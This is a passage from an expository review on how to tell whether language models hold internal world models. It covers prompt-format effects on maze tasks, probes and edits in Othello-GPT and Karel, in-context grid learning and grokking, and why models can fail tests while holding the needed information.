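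However, someone with a general ability to reason by analogy should be able to apply a relation to unfamiliar material, so a scrambled alphabet is a reasonable test of that ability. The conceptual rule still supports Webb and colleagues on one point, because finding the letter two places after T does not require seeing an analogy. An evaluator can test that step separately. If a model reliably finds the letter when asked for it alone but still fails the analogies, trouble with counting is a poor explanation for the failures. But if it cannot find the letter, failing the analogies is little evidence about its ability to reason by analogy.

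Letting the model run a program removes the counting problem but changes what the evaluator is testing. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model with tools may have a capacity that the model lacks by itself. Passing the test with the program suggests that the model can find the relation if the program only does the counting and the model has to work out what to count.

### The form of the input

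The same layout can be easy or hard to read depending on how the evaluator writes it down. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on mazes five to nine cells across, with fifty mazes of each size. One prompt format listed every pair of connected cells by their coordinates, and the other showed the maze as rows of characters, with dots for open cells and hash signs for walls. Li and colleagues call this grid visual, but the models received only text.

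Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to reason step by step, solved 86%, 78% and 80% of the three smallest sizes from the list. From the grid it solved 34%, 28% and 16%. The scores for all four models on the smallest mazes show that the instruction to reason mattered as much as the format:

| Model | List, direct answer | List, step by step | Grid, direct answer | Grid, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
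| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 86% | 34% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 78% | 0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 16% | 30% |

Without the instruction, Gemini actually did better with the grid than with the list. For GPT-5-mini the format made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues conclude that language models do not develop robust spatial world models, and that their reasoning depends on the format and the prompt. If "robust" means that a model can solve the same maze in any format, their results support that conclusion for the models they tested. But a model may build an accurate representation of a maze from a list of connections and fail to build one from a grid of characters. Or it may build one from the grid but not use it to find a route. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that models may encode spatial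 structure without using it consistently. A useful control would have the model translate the grid into a list of connections before asking it for a route. If it translated the grid accurately but still failed to find a route, reading the grid would not be the problem.

Scores also depend on the scoring rule. Li and colleagues counted a route as correct only if it exactly matched a reference solution, although their mazes contained loops, so several routes could work. In the nine-word grid, six equally short routes lead from "apple" to "piano", and a scorer with a single reference would reject five of them. The rule applied to both formats, so it probably does not explain the gap between Gemini's scores on them, but it could make any of the scores too low.

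In another task from the same study, Li and colleagues gave the models a list of a maze's connections and asked whether one cell was closer to a second cell than to a third, measured along the maze's paths. GPT-5-mini correctly answered all four true-or-false questions for each of the fifty smallest mazes, even though it had produced the reference route through mazes of that size less than a third of the time. Luck cannot explain 200 correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 78% on routes but between 46% and 50% on distances, which is no better than guessing. An evaluator's ranking of the two models would therefore depend on the task chosen, with Claude far ahead on routes and GPT-5-mini ahead on distances.

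In that task, the last question repeated the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini usually worked out the answer again from the beginning, which Li and colleagues interpret as a failure to build up knowledge of the maze. This is weak evidence of such a failure, because a person with the maze in front of them might also find it simpler to trace the route again than to search their notes, and Gemini was right at least as often the second time. Claude did refer back to its earlier analysis, but this did not help because its earlier answers were no better than chance.

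### How much computation the system gets

A language model computes each token with a fixed number of layers. If it must immediately say where a counter is after forty moves, it has to work through all forty within those layers, whereas writing down the position after each move lets it work out one move at a time. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that transformers, the design behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in one pass through their layers. Writing out intermediate steps extends what they can compute. This may partly explain the rise in Claude's maze score from 0% to 78%, although the prompt also included advice on how to solve a maze.

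When a model reasons in writing, its performance depends on both how much computation it does and how well it can put steps into words. An experimental model by Geiping and colleagues separates the two, because it can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it filled the blank in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few passes, the model ranked "jars" above the correct answer, "glow sticks". With more passes, the order reversed, although the model's weights were the same and it wrote no reasoning in between.

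The early error does not show that the model lacked the knowledge it needed about jars and things that go in them. But after a few passes, the model may not yet have worked out which objects were too big in this story, so it might have lacked a representation of that particular situation. The same could happen with a new grid that a model has just read about. More computation can help a system work out a layout or use one it has already worked out, and we can't tell from a higher score which of these happened.

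*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started a public dispute over limits of this kind. The researchers gave reasoning models increasingly hard puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. The researchers saw this as a fundamental limit on the models' ability to reason.

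Alex Lawsen, in a short paper that named Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author, objected that the models had to write out every move within a limit on output length. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, models did well. He also objected to a puzzle in which pairs of travellers cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving it.

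Long answers are a serious auxiliary demand even when their length isn't limited. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without an error only 36% of the time. This lowers s even for a model that understands the puzzle completely.

But neither objection covers all of the Apple results. The models' reasoning became shorter as they approached the point of collapse, even though they still had plenty of room to write. They did no better when the prompt contained a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi. One model could solve a tower of five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. A correct program doesn't prove much about planning either, because textbooks have printed the program for the Tower of Hanoi for decades. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that had spread too far, and acknowledged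 mistakes in it. The point at which those models collapsed is now only of historical interest, but the dispute still shows why an evaluator should confirm that every puzzle has a solution and that the answer fits in the space allowed before drawing conclusions from a score of zero.

### Interference between mechanisms

Millière and Rathkopf's remaining factor is interference, in which a system has a mechanism that could solve the problem but something else disrupts it. Their example is a bilingual child who may fail to find a word in one language because the word from the other keeps coming to mind. Similarly, in small networks trained on arithmetic, memorised answers can keep the score low after a general method has formed.

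Interference is harder to identify in a large model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a story in which someone finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly inferred that this person would expect chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, and the model still answered as if the label had misled the person. Two explanations predict this mistake. The model may have only memorised a pattern for such stories, or it may have been able to work out what a person sees through a transparent bag, but the familiar story led it to the usual answer.

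Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to isolating the disturbance. McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely English sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, so the likelihood of the answer affected the score. One explanation is that the model could decode the unlikely sentences but its bias toward likely text caused errors, in which case 13% understates its ability to decode. Another is that it decoded poorly throughout and guessed the likely sentences from the fragments it got right, in which case 51% overstates that ability. Van Duijn and colleagues report that later reasoning models do much better, but that the likelihood of the answer still affects them.

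Kouwenhoven and colleagues went further by directly changing the verb "thinks", which they suspected was biasing the models towards a particular answer. People naturally say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when Bo may not have gone. If Bo certainly went, "knows" would fit better. A model trained on such sentences may learn that "thinks" tends to introduce a mistaken belief. This would raise scores when Ed has not seen his keys move and lower them when he has, which matches the results.

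To test this, they took the instruction-tuned, 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, recorded its internal states on matching stories with "thinks" and with "goes to get", and calculated the difference. They then added this difference to the model's internal states, or subtracted it, while the model completed other stories. Adding it on "goes to get" stories raised the score when the owner had not seen the move and lowered the score when the owner had. Subtracting it on "thinks" stories improved the answers when the owner had seen the move.

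The verb's influence therefore contributed to the errors. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think that such learned patterns may interact with genuine reasoning about beliefs, and that the errors do not necessarily mean this reasoning is absent. The experiment does not show that it is present either. Each story has only two possible answers, so anything that pushes the model towards one room will improve its score on the stories where that room is correct, whether or not the model kept track of what Ed saw.

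## What can be learned by looking inside the system?

To find out whether a model kept track of what Ed saw, a researcher can look for that information in the model's internal states. The usual tool is a probe, a small predictor that takes internal states as its input. Suppose the question is whether a language model encodes the position of the counter on the nine-word grid. A researcher would:

- give the model thousands of sequences of moves, and record the list of numbers that one of its layers produces after each move
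- label each list with the cell that the counter was really on
- train a probe on most of the lists, so that it learns to predict the cell from the numbers
- test the probe on lists from sequences that it has not seen

This procedure trains only the probe and leaves the language model's weights fixed. The simplest probe is linear. For each of the nine cells, it multiplies every number in the list by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the cell with the highest total. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with an extra layer in the middle, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

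If the probe names the right cell far more often than guessing would, the model's internal states encode the position, in the sense that it can be worked out from them. But the model's later layers may not use that information.

### Did the probe do the work?

A probe might also score well because of its own learning. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, which measure what is there. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), compared them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Many early probes looked for parts of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb by memorising the word, without reading any grammatical information from the model.

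Hewitt and Liang's remedy was the control task. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, applies that label wherever the word appears in the text, and trains a probe of the same design on the new labels. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe design's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

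Suppose a probe has to give the row and column of the latest word in a walk over the grid. The control task would scramble the positions of the nine words. If the probe scores 98% on the real layout and 95% on the scrambled one, its selectivity is only 3 points, and it may just be identifying each word and outputting memorised coordinates. If it scores 60% on the scrambled layout, memorisation is a much poorer explanation for the 98%.

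Low selectivity means that we cannot tell what the probe relied on, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research. It does not show that the model lacks the information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe itself. Its probe scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech, although another test in the study had suggested that this probe learned little by itself. One likely reason is that internal states usually encode which word they belong to, which makes random labels for words easier to learn.

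A control works best when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a written chain of reasoning would succeed. Transplants of states from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

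### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Even a perfect control cannot show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers change the network's internal states and check whether its output changes as it should. The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), used the board game Othello. Two players take turns to place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out the discs' current colours takes some calculation.

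Othello-GPT is a small language model trained on 20 million random legal games of Othello. It saw each game only as a list of squares, such as E3 and D3, without the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Another version was trained without any games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on those games, which it could not have memorised, was 0.02%.

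Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was unimpressed by this result, because the network might have stored only the list of moves, and a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to work out the board from that list by itself.

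The edits address much of this objection. The researchers chose one disc in an unfinished game, such as a white disc on E6, and adjusted the network's internal states in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to black. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also receive information from before the edit. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions largely matched, even for boards that no legal game could have produced. The network cannot have worked out those predictions from an altered list of moves, because no list of moves leads to such a board.

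The prediction is also much more specific than in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' stories, which have two possible answers. An edit to the Othello board has to add certain legal moves, remove others and leave the rest unchanged.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained the linear probes' poor results in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the researchers suspected that it encoded each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes classified 99.5% of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", up from about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

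The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let v be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A linear probe for "mine" needs only v, but a probe for "black" has to detect whether v and t are equal. Its score has the form av + bt + c and must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores are a + b + c and −a − b + c in the two black cases, and a − b + c and −a + b + c in the two white cases. Each pair adds up to 2c, which would have to be both positive and negative, so no linear probe can identify black discs from v and t.

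The linear encoding also made the edits simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction, a fixed list of numbers, to the internal states. They tested this on 1,000 positions, counting both illegal moves that the network predicted and legal moves that it missed. The average number of errors per position, judged by the altered board, was:

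| Change to the board | No edit | Edit with the nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Mitchell found this version much more convincing, and writes that she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the board does not fully explain the network's predictions. They compared the layer at which the complete board could first be read with the layer at which the correct moves could. From about the middle of the game, the moves could sometimes be read at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board in late positions still changed the predictions, with an average of only 0.11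 errors. The network can therefore use the board late in the game, but it probably has other ways to reach its answer too.

### Other networks, and a rival account

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on enough random games, each model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard worried that probes can pick up accidental correlations, so they compared the models with one another instead. They learned a mapping that aligned one model's internal states with another's on the same games, then measured how similar the aligned states were. The similarity was 93% between GPT-2 and Bart, and 74% between LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

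Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies. It shows that the result does not depend on one network design, but it is weaker evidence in other respects. Two networks that stored only the list of moves might also have similar internal states. The versions they compared had each trained on only 20,000 games, and 27% of GPT-2's moves and 32% of Bart's on random games were still illegal. They also did not edit the board inside the models, so the similarities do not show that the models use it.

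Some of the apparent board structure may not come from training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions an experiment in which probes were trained on random projections of the moves, with no trained network involved. The probes still found some of the board's geometry, though it was weaker and more jumbled. Finding some of this geometry is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned how the squares are arranged, but the experiment does not explain why edits to particular squares change the right moves.

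In 2024, student researchers in a training programme run by Nanda raised a different challenge. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes their finding that Othello-GPT works out the board with many small rules. One unit in the network responds when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Another marks B4 as empty if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves. Individual rules can be wrong or contradict one another, but together they nearly always give the right board.

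The students agree that the network encodes the board, but they dispute the earlier picture of how it gets from one board to the next. Under a broad definition, a large set of local rules that reliably predicts the next board is still a world model. Mitchell wants a world model to be abstract, compressed and usable in new situations, and she points out that these rules could not easily be adapted to a ten-by-ten board. The edits cannot settle this disagreement, because they test whether later layers use the encoded board, not how earlier layers produced it.

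### A robot on a grid

Othello-GPT learned only from game moves. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, asked whether a network trained on programs would encode what the programs do. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves, turns, and picks up or puts down markers on a grid with obstacles. Each of the 500,000 training examples showed five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turned each starting grid into its final one. The examples never showed the robot's position partway through a program.

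After training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new problems. Jin and Rinard recorded its internal states as it wrote, and trained probes to read from these states the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The best probe reached 82% on a combined score for all three. During the second half of training, this score and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

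As in Othello, the internal states might contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to carry them out. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions meant. Random labels would not have tested it, because a probe that follows instructions would fail on random labels too. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In a more drastic version, "move" meant "turn left", "turn right" meant "move", and the other instructions changed as well. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the new positions from the old internal states. If those states held only a list of instructions, the new probes should have done about as well as the original ones.

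They did worse, as these combined scores show:

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | Drastic change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63% | 57% | 53% |
| One extra layer | 79% | 77% | 67% |
| Two extra layers | 82% | 81% | 76% |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the network encodes more than a list of instructions. The drastic change gives the larger gaps, but four of its five instructions turn the robot, compared with two in the original language, so the robot's direction may be harder to track. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison because the robot follows a mirror image of its original path unless an obstacle gets in the way. With this swap, the gap is clear for the linear probe but small for the strongest one, perhaps because a strong probe can learn to reflect the original position.

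The evidence that the network plans ahead is weaker. The best probe scored 77% at predicting the robot's state two instructions ahead, but knowing the current state and guessing that it won't change would score 76%. For one instruction ahead, that guess would score 84%, compared with 79% for the probe.

None of these tests edited the robot's position to see whether the program changed. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard calls it an open question whether the network uses its internal model to reason as it solves the problem. He says the results are consistent with such use, but "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question".

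### Which world model should a probe look for?

In the studies so far, researchers decided in advance what to look for, such as the whole board or the robot's position. But a system may need only part of the situation. To count the objects in each box, for example, it doesn't need to keep track of which objects they are. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, NeurIPS 2024) distinguishes several levels of detail. A general representation keeps everything needed to predict what any action will do. A narrower one keeps only how good each action is for reaching the goal, and the narrowest keeps only the best next action.

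These levels are hard to separate in Othello. Li, Cao and Cheung point out that most of the board can be recovered from the list of legal moves, so a network trained to predict legal moves has to encode most of the board. They therefore designed a task in which the levels differ. The model reads a description of a row of containers, the objects in them and a desired arrangement. It then has to move left or right, pick objects up and put them down until they match that arrangement.

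With two worked examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reached the goal in 3% of cases. After further training on the task, it did so in 88%. The researchers trained probes on the internal state from which the model computes its next action. On their scale, 0 is what guessing would achieve and 100 is perfect:

| What the probe looked for | With two examples | After further training |
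| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the agent is | 17 | 98 |
| Which objects are within reach | 44 | 91 |
| Which object to handle next | 12 | 80 |
| Which way to go next, or whether to act here | 18 | 92 |
| What every container holds | 4 | 8 |
| The containers' names | 21 | 18 |

The trained model was much better at the task, and its internal state contained much more of the information the goal required, but hardly any more about the general situation. Other models that did well showed the same pattern. An evaluator who looked only for the contents of every container would have concluded that the model had almost no world model, even though it represented the agent's location almost perfectly.

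The result also depends on which internal states the probe uses. When Li, Cao and Cheung used the states at the objects' own names instead, they could recover the contents of the containers with a score of 96. Some of this may reflect little more than the wording of the prompt, which names each object next to its container. Still, the general picture was missing only from the internal states at the point where the model chose its next action.

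### When a probe or an edit fails

A failed probe raises Duhem's problem again, because the prediction that it would succeed also assumes that the researcher chose the right layer, the right word in the prompt and the right form of encoding. In 2022, linear probes for black and white discs made it look as though Othello-GPT barely represented the board, but the model was encoding discs as the current player's or the opponent's. A failure is more informative if the same kind of probe succeeds on a system known to have the information, and if probes of several designs fail at every layer.

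An edit that doesn't change the network's output is ambiguous for similar reasons. The researcher may have changed the wrong numbers, another part of the network may have restored the original information, or the network may have reached the same answer by a different route.

A successful edit shows only that the network uses its world model on the task being tested. Editing Othello-GPT's internal board representation shows that the network uses it to predict legal moves, which is its only task. A language model performs many tasks, and a successful edit on one leaves the others untested.

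Editing a system's internal model can help to estimate u, the chance that the system uses that model on a given type of question. Suppose the answers match the edited layout on 63% of questions, and the system is known to answer correctly 90% of the time when it uses a layout. If the edits work reliably and answers rarely match the edited layout by chance, u is about 0.63 / 0.9, or 0.7. Unreliable edits would make this estimate too low.

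Richens, Abel and colleagues raise a more basic concern about using edits to establish that a world model exists in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Researchers usually require the system to respond to each edit consistently, as if the world itself had changed. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Requiring consistent responses is therefore close to assuming that the system has the model, and Richens and colleagues warn that the argument risks being circular.

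The warning has limited force against the Othello result, because the researchers tested whether the predictions followed the edits, and the edits could have failed. It matters more when responses are inconsistent. A system with an accurate map but a poor planner might respond badly to many edits, and anyone who made consistency part of the definition would have to say that it had no map. Richens and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method, which recovers a world model from behaviour alone. If planning errors spoil an agent's behaviour, the method may miss what the agent has learned, though a probe may still find it.

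## Have systems failed a test while holding the information they needed?

Researchers have found the information needed for a correct answer inside several systems that were failing a test. The study closest to the nine-word grid, by Lepori and colleagues, builds on an earlier experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. In that experiment, reported in *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed sixteen unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. The title is short for "in-context learning of representations", meaning that a model forms new internal states for familiar words from the prompt alone. They gave Llama only the list of words from a random walk over the grid.

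To see whether Llama's internal states reflected the layout, Park and colleagues took the last 50 words of the walk and averaged the states for each word at a given layer. They plotted these averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After a long enough walk, the plot looked like the grid. In another version, the layout was a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were close together in the plot at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, and nearly opposite each other by layer 26.

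Plots can mislead, so the researchers also computed a quantity called the Dirichlet energy. For every pair of words that are neighbours on the grid, it takes the squared distance between their average states, and it adds these up:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbouring words i and j.

The energy falls as neighbours become more alike. It reached its minimum shortly before Llama's accuracy (the total probability the model gives to valid next words) began to climb steeply. So for a while, the internal states already contained the layout but the predictions were still poor.

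Prior knowledge can make such a layout easy to miss. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the model predicted the new order well after enough context. But the two main directions in its representations still showed the calendar order, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth directions.

However, a model can continue the walk without any layout by finding earlier occurrences of the current word and copying whatever came next. Park and colleagues compared Llama with a simple memoriser that knows a word's neighbours once the word has appeared. If each word in the list were an independent random draw from n words, the chance that a given word has appeared after l draws would be 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l, or 87% for 25 words and 50 draws. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly, unlike the memoriser's, but other kinds of copying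 remain possible. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes a blog post by Arditi, who found that some of Llama's attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) copy in this way. Arditi argued that these heads fully explain the rise in accuracy as they gather statistics on which word follows which.

If that is right, the grid in the internal states may be a by-product that the model doesn't use to make predictions. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues changed the states along the main directions of the plot and found that this affected the model's ability to predict valid words, which is some evidence that the model does use the grid. But even if the grid helps the model continue the walk, it might not help with anything else.

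### The same walk in two prompt formats

Lepori and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2, all open models. In their first experiment, the models had to predict the next word of a walk, which was presented in two formats. In one, the walk was at the start of the model's own response, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message with an instruction to predict the next word, so the formatting tokens that mark the end of the message and the start of the response came between the walk and the model's answer.

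The researchers tested each model on each layout with 1,000 different word arrangements. The models reliably gave a valid word when they continued the walk directly, but struggled when they had to answer after the interval.

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models had learned the layout less well from the user's message. They compared the two formats on Dirichlet energy and on the correlation between how far apart two words' internal states are and how many steps separate the words on the layout. Both measures were about equal across formats, and the small difference favoured the format in which the models failed. Using walks of 1,500 words did not help.

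This is strong evidence against the idea that a worse layout caused the models to fail. It is weaker evidence about what was available when they answered, because the measurements came from the words of the walk and not from the tokens after it. Arditi's copying heads could also explain the gap simply. A head that works by finding earlier occurrences of the current word does well if the walk's last word is the current token, but may fail if a formatting token comes in between. If so, the models did not need the layout in either format. Either way, the internal measurements show that the models had learned something about the grid, though an evaluator who saw only the scores after the interval might have concluded that they had learned nothing.

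### Two steps down

In the second experiment, the model cannot get the answer by copying. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two cells below it, and then a new word to pair. On the nine-word grid, the examples might be "apple" with "cloud" and "chair" with "glove", and the answer for "river" would be "piano". The two words in each of these pairs are never adjacent in the walk, so the model has to combine steps. Lepori and colleagues also tried a rule of one step down and, on the five-by-five grid, two steps down and one across. Most prompts included ten examples.

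The open models did badly. Among their better results was about 40% on the four-by-four grid, for both the one-step and the two-step rule, and shortcuts could account for much of that score. For the one-step rule, Lepori and colleagues calculate that picking any word that had appeared next to the question word in the walk would succeed 33% of the time. Only eight pairs of words on the grid fit the two-step rule, and the prompt used six of them as examples. That leaves three words, apart from the question word, that appear in no example, and picking one of these at random would also score 33%, without any knowledge of the layout.

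The models might have failed because they could not work out the rule from the examples. To test this, Lepori and colleagues listed each word with its grid coordinates and gave the same kind of examples. Scores were typically much higher, and some models passed more than 75% of the time on the four-by-four grid. Those models could infer the rule and apply it when they had the layout in writing.

This control also gives a rough estimate of u, the chance that a system uses the model it has. If s, the chance of passing when it uses the model, is 0.75 and g, the chance of passing when it doesn't, is 0.33, then a score of 40% means that 0.75u + 0.33(1 − u) = 0.40, so u is about 0.17. If the models never found the shortcut, g would be zero and u would be about 0.53, which is still far from 1. The estimate is crude, partly because a layout written in the prompt may be easier to apply than one held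 in internal states.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the models' internal states for the same words in the walk and in the examples, and found that the states in the examples reflected the grid less well. They interpret this as a sign that the models were not deploying the layout. However, this difference could also be the reason the models failed. They had the layout while reading the walk, but may not have carried enough of it forward to the place where they had to work out the rule. In Li, Cao and Cheung's container study, too, information that was readable earlier in the prompt was mostly missing where the model chose its action.

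Researchers could help determine why the models failed by copying the internal states from the walk into the matching words of the examples. If the scores rose, the problem would be carrying the layout forward. If they stayed low, the models might be unable to use the layout for this purpose even when it was present in the examples. Lepori and colleagues instead relied on comparisons of scores and internal measurements, so their claim that the layout was largely inert is an inference from the failures and the controls.

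Another possible explanation for the poor results was that the models did not connect the examples with the walk. A further prompt tested this by including three complete rounds of the task, each with a 500-word walk and three examples, before the final question. The models still did poorly.

### The reasoning models

A reasoning model could avoid the problem by writing the layout down, as in the control. Lepori and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5) walks of 1,500 words, or 1,500 adjacent pairs for the lines. Many of them did much better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on the grids.

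Both Gemini models reached ceiling when the prompt stated the grid outright, so they had no trouble with the rule. The researchers could not measure whether the models had encoded the grid from the walk, because Google and OpenAI do not give outsiders access to their models' internal states. Instead, they asked the two Gemini models to describe the structure behind 1,000 walks. Another copy of Gemini Pro graded the descriptions and accepted any that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if every word was in the wrong place. The models did well but not perfectly on this lenient test, and they must have had the complete layout less often than they passed.

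We cannot tell from this evidence whether these models lacked the layout or had it but didn't use it. Most of them predicted the next word of a walk fairly well, but they could have done so by looking up earlier occurrences. Their scores on the rule improved, but did not become perfect, when they were told the size of the grid and that the examples paired one position with another. This suggests that part of the difficulty was working out the layout from the walk.

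Written reasoning did not always help. Limiting Gemini Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning usually lowered its scores, but Gemini Flash sometimes did much better when it could not reason in writing. Lepori and colleagues speculate that this forced Flash to rely on its internal states, which probably reflected the layout, rather than on faulty written steps. If so, a larger reasoning budget can lower u as well as raise it. Testing this explanation would require examining Flash's internal states.

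### A general method behind a poor score

Researchers can follow a method as it forms in a small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

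The finished network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. To add a and b, it scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is a whole number. The score is 1 if c is the right answer. With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k, and these waves all peak together only at the right answer. When Nanda, Chan and colleagues removed the five waves, performance fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved it.

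They then examined saved copies of the network from earlier in training. When they kept only the five waves, the network's error began to fall after about 1,400 passes, long before the ordinary test score improved. Over the same period, removing the five waves increasingly damaged its answers on the training sums, so the network was coming to rely on the waves for those sums. This phase lasted until about pass 9,400. The test score jumped only in the next phase, which lasted until pass 14,000, as training removed the memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf count this arithmetic case as interference.

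An evaluator who tested the network at pass 9,000 would have seen it fail most new sums even though its weights already held much of the right method. The method was probably not complete, because the error using only the five waves continued to fall during the last phase. The evaluator would also have had trouble finding the method, because nobody at pass 9,000 would have known which waves to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers usually derive measures like this five-wave error from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages.

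### An intermediate answer in the wrong place

Information can also appear at a point in the computation where the system can't use it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this without written reasoning, a model must first identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono within one pass through its layers. The researchers built 82,020 such prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six open models. They discarded prompts that a model could answer without "Imagine", or without "the performer of", since those need no intermediate step.

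They then selected failures in which the model answered each part correctly on its own. It could complete "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is", but not the combined prompt. In these cases, the model certainly had the facts somewhere in its weights.

To find the intermediate answer, Biran and colleagues took the model's internal state at the word "Imagine" and inserted it into a different prompt, which led the model to describe whatever that state encoded. In 41% to 78% of the failures, depending on the model, it named the right person or thing. They suspected that this answer often emerged too late. Earlier layers retrieve the first fact and later layers the second, so if the first step finishes late, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact.

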